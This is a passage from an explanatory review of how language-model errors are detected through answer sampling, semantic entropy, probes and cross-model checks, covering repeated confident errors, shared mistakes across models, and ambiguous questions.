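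For the same check on GSM8K, the researchers measured difficulty by counting the calculation steps in the reference solution. This count predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.65, against 0.87 for entropy, so entropy must distinguish between problems with similar numbers of steps. The researchers recommend that anyone who tests such a score also report a difficulty baseline.

The two arithmetic runs used the same 96 questions and the same models, and differed only in the random draws. Semantic entropy's AUROC still changed by 0.037, so smaller differences between methods mean little in a test of this size. An earlier pilot with 15 questions produced an AUROC of 0.93.

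Answer length can create a spurious result in another way. Some automatic graders compare an answer's wording with a reference, and may mark long answers as wrong because they contain extra words. If an uncertainty score also rises with length, as some do, it will appear to predict errors because both the score and the grader depend on length. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that a bias shared by the grader and the score distorts AUROC rankings, and they found such distortions when testing eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading. Language models acting as judges were the graders least affected by length.

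Graders also make plain mistakes. Pishehvar and colleagues wrote a program to grade PopQA responses that kept only the last sentence of each response before looking for the right answer. One response correctly called George Rankin a politician and then gave his years in parliament, so the program discarded the answer and marked the response wrong. After the researchers fixed this, the large model's accuracy on a small sample rose from 12% to 28%. The low scores hadn't revealed the fault because they just made the models look weak. Datta and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer, and checked this rule by hand. On average, it was correct for more than 95% of English responses and more than 88% of those in the other languages.

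Answer keys can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that among 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for language models, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. This hides the quality of a good score. Suppose a model is really right on 60 questions out of 100, but the key marks ten of these answers as wrong. A score that separates right from wrong perfectly would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.9. The model's consistent right answers would also look like confident errors. (Faulty keys are probably less common for simple trivia.)

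Even when an answer is marked correctly, the result may depend on how the prompt was set up. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions under 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It measured how reliably a single configuration shows which questions are hard for a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. Most tests of uncertainty scores mark each question under a single configuration, so some of the errors they try to predict are caused by the choice of prompt.

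### How many samples are enough?

Suppose ten samples all give the same answer. The model may still give a different answer some of the time. If it does so with probability d, the chance that ten samples all agree on the usual answer is (1 − d)¹⁰. The largest d that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this is

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So ten agreeing samples are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that dissents from its own answer about a quarter of the time.

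| Samples, all in agreement | Highest dissent rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When more than about 20 samples all agree, the upper limit on how often the model would give a different answer is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. This is a worst case for one question considered alone. If a model's answers to a certain kind of question are nearly always either very consistent or widely varied, ten matching samples usually mean that its answers to that question are consistent. But a model that departs from its usual answer 20% of the time will still give ten matching answers in 11% of checks, and someone who checks thousands of questions will see this happen many times.

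This is consistent with the finding that five samples were as good as ten on GSM8K, because that comparison used AUROC. AUROC depends on the ranking of many questions, so errors in individual scores partly cancel out. That averaging doesn't help someone who wants assurance about one particular answer, such as a drug dose.

### Cutting the cost

Methods that compare samples typically use five to ten, which takes about five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Long texts require far more. In the biography test, each claim required 18 new answers and each biography had about seven claims, so checking one text took nearly 130 answers, in addition to writing the questions and grouping the answers. According to Li and colleagues, the extra computation for sampling was less worthwhile on question answering than on reasoning and programming tasks.

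Adaptive sampling draws more answers for questions whose semantic entropy is harder to estimate. Ciosek and colleagues start with an estimate, based on 200 training questions, of how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have. After each sample, their program works out which values of the semantic entropy are still plausible, and it stops sampling once that range is narrow enough.

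The program also uses the probability of each sampled answer, so even one sample gives a usable estimate of the entropy. Suppose the model gave "It's Paris" a probability of 0.9. The answers that mean Paris then have a combined probability of at least 0.9, and if there is only one other meaning, the entropy can't exceed 0.33.

On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as the 2024 procedure to reach the same AUROC. Its better estimate helps most when there are few samples. With two samples per question, its AUROC for Llama 3.2 on trivia questions was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78. The method requires token probabilities, so it can't be used on models whose companies hide them.

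Sampling can also be made faster by reusing calculations, because sampled answers often begin with the same words. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 2 and found that more than 70% of pairs of responses to the same question shared an opening. Their program stores the calculations for these openings and runs the model again only where a new response departs from the earlier ones. It also lowers the temperature for words that contribute little to the answer, so that more of the text matches. The method made sampling up to three times as fast without lowering AUROC.

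Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling once they are in use. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train them as follows:

1. Have the model answer each training question once, and record its internal activity at one token in one layer.
2. Draw ten more samples at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Choose a cut-off that divides the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, with as little variation as possible within each.
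4. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the group from the recorded activity.

Once trained, the probe needs the activity from only one answer. It can also use the activity at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly worse results. Training doesn't require an answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues traced some of the highest values to a dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question. A separate test suggests that the probes also detect something about the model's uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama 2 passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26%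 to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training included no questions with passages.

Semantic entropy probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers when both were tested on question sets they had trained on. On unfamiliar sets, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 10 points higher in AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activity than truth is, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself and truth depends on the outside world. The semantic entropy probes still did worse than drawing ten samples.

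In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.71 on question answering, well above the 0.62 for semantic entropy. This is surprising, because the probes are trained to imitate semantic entropy. Five samples give a noisy score for any one question, and a probe that learns from many questions may average out some of that noise. It may also pick up other signs of error in the model's activity. The probes' results varied between models, however, from 0.81 for one Llama model to only 0.65 for one of the Qwen3 models.

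## When does a model give the same wrong answer every time?

Comparing a model's answers can reveal an error only if the answers differ. A model that gives a false answer with a probability of 0.99 will give it in ten out of ten samples about 90% of the time, which looks the same as agreement on a well-known fact.

A model can repeat an error for at least four reasons. It may have learned a popular falsehood, or it may have learned the right answer but fail to give it for some wordings of the question. It may also give a default guess to questions it can't answer, or build on a mistake it made earlier in the same text. Rewording the question can expose some of these errors and starting a new conversation can expose others, but the model may still repeat a popular falsehood after both changes.

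### How much of a model's error is systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a question into a systematic and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias, in this statistical sense, is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" for the random share of the error over a set of questions:

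error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

At 0, the model makes the same error every time, and at 1, its errors are pure scatter around the truth.

They measured error in three ways, with similar results. The easiest to calculate is the Brier score, which treats an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other, and takes the squared distance between two lists. The 60/40 model's average answer to the sotorasib question is (0.6, 0.4) and the truth is (1, 0), so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

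| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G12C 60% of the time, G12D 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Always G12D | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A random birthday out of 365 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the last row, the random birthdays hardly ever repeat, but half of the error still counts as systematic because the average of the guesses is far from the true date. The random share is therefore not the same as the share of errors that another sample would change.

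Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question from three commercial models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and from the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions. The random share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Part of the increase occurred because harder questions take longer, but the random share was also higher in long responses than in short responses to the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

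The effect of model size depended on difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, size reduced bias faster than variance, so the random share of the error stayed level or grew, though this trend was noisy. Disagreement among answers should therefore be more useful on long, hard tasks than on short questions that a strong model nearly always gets right. On those short questions, a larger share of the few remaining errors is likely to repeat.

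Averaging more samples doesn't reduce systematic error. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 responses per question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of responses, as expected in theory, but the bias did not change. For the 60/40 model, averaging ten responses would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.048 but leave bias² at 0.32.

These findings all come from tasks where the researchers saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve.

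### Popular falsehoods

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each supplied with both right and wrong answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare spread with probes in 11 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with one of the supplied answers, recorded its internal activity at the last token, and trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. On questions the probes had not seen, their AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

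The probes did far better on these questions than semantic entropy or asking the model whether an answer was true. All three methods did about equally well on ordinary question sets. We would expect these results if models repeat misconceptions consistently while their internal activity still differs between the falsehood and the truth.

The difference turned out to be simple. The researchers reduced the activity to between two and eight dimensions and averaged it separately for right and wrong answers, which gave two central points. A new answer's score then depends only on its distances to the "right" point, d₁, and to the "wrong" point, d₂:

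confidence = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

An answer at a distance of 1 from the right point and 2 from the wrong one scores 0.73. This rule's AUROC was within 0.02 of the trained probe's. The activity also influences what the models write. Pushing it along the line between the right and wrong points changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points.

However, the comparison favours the probes in two ways. First, they are trained with an answer key, and what they learn may not carry over to other question sets. Probes trained on one set had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in post-trained models with at least a billion parameters. Second, the probes judged answers that the researchers supplied. Semantic entropy cannot show which of two supplied answers is right, because it gives only one score per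 question. Cho and colleagues leave applying their probes to freely written text for future work.

A model doesn't always give the same wrong answer to a question about a misconception. Semantic entropy did well on TruthfulQA when Aichberger and colleagues tested it on older models. A model whose training text contained both a falsehood and its correction may switch between them, and that disagreement can reveal the error. Semantic entropy misses the error if the model consistently repeats the falsehood.

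### Certain errors on facts the model knows

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors that ignorance can't explain. They tested small open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on trivia and on real Google searches:

1. Ask a question after three solved examples. Record the model's most probable answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5.
2. Count the fact as known if all six answers match the reference, and as unknown if none do.
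3. Put the known questions into a different prompt, such as one that asks for accurate answers, and record the errors.
4. Measure how certain the model is of each wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap to the runner-up, or semantic entropy.

The models knew roughly two thirds of the trivia answers and one third of the answers to the searches, and fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between. Under the new prompts, they got 3–14% of the known facts wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

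The researchers counted an error as certain if the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a balanced sample. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were certain by this standard, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These errors are serious but uncommon. Everyday prompts caused errors on roughly 4–11% of the known facts, so even if 43% of those errors were certain, they would affect fewer than one known fact in 20.

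*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier study by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), found a similar range of 10–40% and introduced the name CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". One of its prompts imitated a child working on a school project, and another introduced Bob, the weaker of two students, who only needs to pass a test. A model answering as Bob may be imitating a poor student, so its errors are weak evidence that it fails to use what it knows. The later study is more convincing on this point because plain requests for accuracy had nearly the same effect.

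Some high-certainty errors also recurred across prompts. On the Google searches, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the high-certainty errors under two different everyday prompts overlapped by 13–27%, depending on the model. Random groups of errors of the same size overlapped by 4–10%. So these errors aren't just noise, but most of those found with one prompt did not recur with high certainty under another.

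Rewording the prompt is therefore a better test for errors of this type than resampling. The model may give the same answer every time the prompt that produced "Arctic fox" is repeated, but a different prompt produced "polar bear" six times out of six.

The exact percentages deserve caution for two reasons. First, six matching answers at a low temperature don't prove knowledge. The 60/40 model gives G12C as its most probable answer and repeats it in all five samples 16% of the time, so it would sometimes pass as knowing the answer. Second, the study measures semantic entropy with the unweighted formula from 2023, which can give misleading results for models divided between answers. The two measures based on token probabilities don't have this problem, and the study also found many errors made with certainty when using them.

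The researchers checked their division into known and unknown facts by steering the models, which means adding a fixed vector to their internal activity. The vector pointed from the average activity for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should work better where the model already has the answer. On the trivia questions, it left most of the errors on known facts uncorrected, but it corrected 13–21% of them, compared with only 5–7% of the errors on unknown facts.

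Hidden knowledge is harder to reach. For example, in tests by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe identified answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. An answer absent from 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample. Simhi and colleagues would class such a fact as unknown, because their test requires the model to produce the answer.

### Default guesses

A model that lacks the relevant information can still give the same wrong answer every time. It may default to one guess, such as the most common name of the right kind.

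*The Direction of Ignorance* by Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) describes one mechanism that pulls models towards common words. When the context gives few clues, a model's predictions move towards the raw frequencies of tokens in its training text. For a token w, the researchers write the prediction as

p(w | context) ∝ f(w)^λ × L(w),

where f(w) is the token's frequency, L(w) is the support it gets from the context, and λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. Suppose the context supports two names equally, but one is ten times as common as the other. At λ = 0 the model is evenly split between them. At 0.5 it gives the common name a probability of 76%, and at 1 it gives it 91%. In the last case, ten samples would all produce the common name 39% of the time, although the model has no information that favours it.

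In Llama-3.2-3B, λ was lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the". It also fell as a model read further into an encyclopedia article, but stayed high when the words were in random order. Larger models generally relied less on frequency. In long passages, λ became slightly negative in Llama-3.1-70B, meaning that the model favoured rarer words.

Liu and colleagues didn't establish whether this makes a model repeat wrong answers to factual questions. A clear question gives the model information, so raw frequency may have little influence on the answer. The model more plausibly defaults to the answer that usually follows questions of the same type. If 40% of the little-known people in the training text are politicians, training with log loss leads a model to answer "politician" with a probability of 0.4 when it doesn't know someone's occupation. Rewarding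 right answers can then push this probability towards 1, as it does for any best guess.

Recent evidence on post-trained models fits this account. Huang and colleagues collected errors in which the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. These made up 11% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors and 13% of Qwen3-8B's on about 22,000 factual questions. They then drew ten new answers to a selection of the questions and counted how many of the errors persisted. They also tested whether they could use the share of votes to separate 500 of these errors from 500 right answers given with equally high probability.

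| Result for answers with a probability of at least 95% | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that persist at a temperature of 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| Errors that persist at a temperature of 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| New samples that are right, at 0.7 | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| AUROC of the vote share | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| AUROC of next-token entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The vote share was hardly better than chance, but the test was unusually hard for it because the models gave every answer a probability of at least 95%. Right and wrong answers alike therefore got nearly all the votes, so their vote shares barely differed. The result doesn't apply to the other 87–89% of the models' errors, which had lower probabilities. Persistence also depended on temperature, and fewer than half of the errors persisted at 1.0, the setting that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy.

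The reported figures are also inconsistent. Besides AUROC, the researchers give the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of separation on which 1 is perfect. The vote share scores 0.981 with Mistral and 1.000 with Qwen. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly cannot have an AUROC of 0.516, so at least some of these numbers must be wrong. The persistence of the errors is better supported than the exact AUROCs.

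Entropy at the next token worked better because it uses the small probabilities of alternatives that rarely appear in ten samples. In a related test on two other versions of Mistral-7B, probes trained on activity in a late layer did better still. They separated high-certainty wrong answers from high-certainty right ones with an AUROC of about 0.80.

The same study gives some indication of which errors made with certainty are guesses. It measured where the right answer's first token ranked among all the tokens the model could have written. On trivia questions about well-known subjects, the median rank was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen, so the right answer was often close to the top. On PopQA's obscure subjects, the median rank was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. Errors on well-known subjects therefore look more like failures to use available knowledge, and errors on obscure ones more like confident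 guesses. None of these studies tested whether the repeated guess was also the most frequent name.

### Early errors that later text builds on

A model that has written a false statement often goes on to support it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied how this affects long answers. Open models from three families wrote about people and other topics, and a version of Claude with web search checked each claim.

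False claims came in runs. Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported about 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the figures were about 74% and 80%. Hard topics would also produce runs of errors, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

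Larger models made fewer false claims overall, although the paper's title suggests that they are less reliable. On one set of open-ended questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. But the false-claim rate rose proportionally more within an answer as model size increased. The largest model began with a false-claim rate of about 11%, which rose by about 150% by the end.

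Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy still detects errors that follow other errors. The table compares the average semantic entropy of the first false claim in a run with that of the false claims directly after it.

| Model | First false claim | Later false claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
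| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones, so semantic entropy was lowest where most of the false claims were. This is probably because the first error makes the rest of the story easier to predict. For example, once a biography gives someone the wrong profession, that profession narrows the range of awards the model is likely to invent.

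To explain this, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger reference model, the "oracle". For every token the model might write, the disagreement between them is

δ = log p(model) − log p(oracle).

The average of δ² is the square of the average disagreement plus the variance of the disagreement across possible tokens, much as Hägele and colleagues split error into bias and variance. After the first false claim, the model became confident again before its text returned to agreement with the oracle, a stronger model. The model's own entropy fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve.

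Chakrabarti concludes that no detector that uses only the model's own probabilities can detect all of the error. This is right in the sense that such a detector must give the same score whenever the probabilities are the same, whatever the facts are. But the probabilities can still correlate with the facts, and the model's entropy did rise at the first false claim.

The test of semantic entropy also averages scores over false claims only, so it leaves out the comparison with true claims, which matters most for detection. If true claims in the same part of the text had an average entropy of 0.05, a false claim with an entropy of 0.167 would still stand out, and the detector could work as well there as at the start of the run. An AUROC for true and false claims that follow an error would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. Chakrabarti presents the result as evidence about the mechanism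 rather than as a comparison of detectors.

An experiment by Chakrabarti gives stronger evidence that the disagreement causes later errors. Where the model and the oracle diverged, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities so that the disagreement varied less across possible tokens but kept the same average. In six models, this removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. Because the method needs a stronger model at every step, it can test the cause but is not a practical remedy.

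Repeated sampling can reveal a claim that is wrong because of an earlier mistake in the same text, but this depends on where the new samples begin. SelfCheckGPT has the model write each comparison text from the start, so the model can avoid the first mistake, and the later claims will then change too. The long-text version of semantic entropy gives the model all the text before a claim and then asks about that claim, so the new answers may rely on the same false premise. Asking without the earlier text avoids this, as long as the question names the person or event in full.

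### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Asking a second model may expose errors that repeating the question to the first can't. This should work well for errors that only one model makes. In the experiments on known facts, two models' errors on facts known to both overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of errors are identical.

Models share many other errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

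| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a model from a different company reduced the agreement only slightly, by two points on HELM and seven on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the researchers estimate that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. The strongest models, which people would most want to check against each other, therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

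Checking a model's answers against a second model's is less useful when the two make the same errors. Suppose 10% of the first model's answers are wrong, and the second model confirms 90% of the right ones. If it also confirms 10% of the wrong ones, only 1.2% of the confirmed answers are wrong. If it confirms 60% of the wrong ones, 6.9% of the confirmed answers are wrong, which is not much better than the original 10%.

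The figures from the leaderboards probably overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even unrelated models would then often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this. They had 38 recent models answer the questions of ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, five times each. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. The share expected by chance is

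E = h × pq / (p + q − pq),

where p and q are the two models' error rates and h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. The final score is

κ = (observed share − E) / (1 − E).

If both models are wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.5, chance would give them the same wrong answer in 12.5% of cases. If the observed share is 25%, κ is 0.14, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

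Some pairs of models shared far fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, because texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together. They corrected for how often each model used each character. The average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, which still shared more errors than chance would produce. When they measured how much the answers differed in meaning instead, κ was nearly the same for the most similar pairs (0.141) and the most different (0.139). A difference in the content of two models' answers to open questions therefore isn't enough reason to rely on them for an independent check.

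Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, that all 37 models in the study had failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models had chosen the same "wrong" option. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous agreement was better evidence of the right answer than the key on these questions, although the paper describes them as exceptional. Faulty keys may also partly explain why more accurate models share more errors, since questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of those that strong models fail.

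Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had a model grade others against its own answers instead of the answer key. The grader marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also marked right answers as wrong where it had erred, which lowered the scores of more accurate models.

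Evidence from outside the models, such as a document, measurement, calculation or program output, can expose errors that they all share. Chakrabarti recommends that detectors include such a reference, and the probes that did well on TruthfulQA already depended on one, an answer key, during training. But the source has to be independent of the error. If a model learned a falsehood because many web pages repeat it, a search may return those same pages, so a laboratory record or an official register would be a better check.

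## When do answers vary for reasons other than ignorance?

A model's answers can vary because a question has many correct answers. If someone asks a model ten times to name a prime number and gets ten different primes, the semantic entropy is 2.30, the same as for ten different invented birthdays. Anyone who treats high entropy as a sign of guessing would discard ten correct answers.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world, and learning more does not remove it. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no amount of training data would let a model improve on a 50% probability of heads for a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so the right information removes it. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues,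 2024) illustrates both kinds with text about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model's uncertainty about how to continue it comes from a missing fact. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, regardless of how much information the model has.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) further separates questions with several right answers from unclear questions, because the two call for different responses.

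| Why answers vary | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | What is the target of sotorasib? | Look it up, or decline to answer |
| The question has several right answers | Name an animal that lives in the desert | Accept any right answer |
| The question is unclear | How many levels are there in Pac-Man? (256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty levels off) | Ask what the user means |

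Ambiguous questions are common. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite a finding that more than half of natural queries are ambiguous. They put the share at about 16% even in TriviaQA, whose trivia questions researchers usually treat as having one answer each.

### Why a single entropy figure mixes the two

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the distinction as a sum. Let p* be the true distribution of right answers to a question, and p the distribution of the model's answers. Then

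total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The aleatoric part is H(p*), the entropy of the right answers. The epistemic part is KL(p* ‖ p), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is 0 when they are identical.

One of their questions asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. Elsa and Anna are both right, and the researchers estimate their true shares at 0.67 and 0.33. A model that answers in these proportions has an entropy of 0.63 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. The 60/40 model has nearly the same entropy on the sotorasib question, 0.67, but only one of its answers is right, so its aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and its epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

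Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can tell whether answers vary because the model is ignorant or because the question has more than one right answer. The same split between answers would reflect perfect knowledge if the true answers were split that way, and a serious error if the true distribution were different. This problem doesn't arise when a question has only one right answer. If the model gives no answer a probability above 0.6, then it gives the right answer at most 0.6, so scattered answers always mean that the model is missing something. Most tests of semantic entropy have used questions with one right answer.

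### Tests on questions with several answers

To test the methods on other questions, Tomov and colleagues adapted two datasets, MAQA (468 questions in their version) and AmbigQA (2,553). They reworded each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They estimated each answer's true share from how often it appeared with the question's subject in English Wikipedia. Heat, fuel and oxygen, for instance, had counts of 31, 32 and 25. Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar distributions.

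The researchers tested base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the table gives the range of scores across all six. The scores work like AUROC but measure how often a method ranks the question with more epistemic uncertainty above the one with less.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
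| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores ranked the models' uncertainty in the wrong direction. The problem was worse in larger models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, semantic entropy's performance improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the right answers, so the variation in their answers still reflects ignorance. A larger model's answers are more likely to vary because it knows several right ones.

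However, these figures do not show how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers. A model that names Elsa every time is always right, but it has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9 under this definition because it never says Anna. The post-trained models often behaved like this, with an entropy near zero even on questions with several answers. Their scores are low partly because their answers don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia, which doesn't matter to someone who wants one correct answer.

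Goloburda and colleagues give more direct evidence because they marked each answer simply as right or wrong. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one with a key detail removed. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. They evaluated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it works as well as possible.

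Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one answer and 0.429 on questions with several, where it was less useful but still far better than chance. All 16 scores were lower on questions with several answers. The score for the models' stated confidence dropped the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

Unclear questions also lowered the scores, but for the opposite reason. The models rarely asked what the user meant. They usually chose one interpretation and answered it confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. The researchers counted any answer to an unclear question as wrong, even a sensible guess at its meaning. An unclear question can therefore produce false reassurance as well as a false alarm. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original dataset, also found that ambiguous questions, most of which still appear to ask for a single answer, disturbed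 uncertainty scores less than questions with several answers.

High entropy isn't a reliable sign that a question is ambiguous either. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the semantic entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to separate ambiguous from clear questions in AmbigQA and got an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.73.

### Suggesting an answer to the model

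If the answers alone can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a test has to collect something else. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, put a candidate answer in the prompt and measure whether the model's probabilities change. A model that knows a question has several right answers learns nothing from hearing one of them, so its probabilities should stay the same. A model that is unsure is more likely to adopt the suggestion. Their test, which others call iterative prompting, has five steps:

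1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. For each one, write a new prompt that gives it as a possible answer and then repeats the question. Tomov and colleagues used the wording "A possible answer to the question … is …".
3. Record the probability of every sampled answer under each new prompt.
4. Group the answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group.
5. Calculate how much the new answer depends on the suggested one.

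The last step uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I = Σ p(a) p(b | a) ln [p(b | a) / p(b)].

Here p(a) is the probability that the model gives the answer a without any suggestion, p(b | a) is the probability that it answers b after someone suggests a, and p(b) is the average probability of b over all the suggestions. If suggestions make no difference, p(b | a) equals p(b), so the logarithm and the score are both 0. The table shows two invented cases.

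| | *Frozen* princess (Elsa/Anna) | Sotorasib (G12C/G12D) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 67/33 | 60/40 |
| After suggesting the first answer | 67/33 | 90/10 |
| After suggesting the second answer | 67/33 | 15/85 |
| Entropy | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.31 |

Entropy barely distinguishes the two questions, but mutual information does. The sotorasib answers have an entropy of 0.67, which falls to an average of 0.36 once we know what was suggested. The mutual information is the difference, 0.31, which is the part of the entropy that depends on the suggestion.

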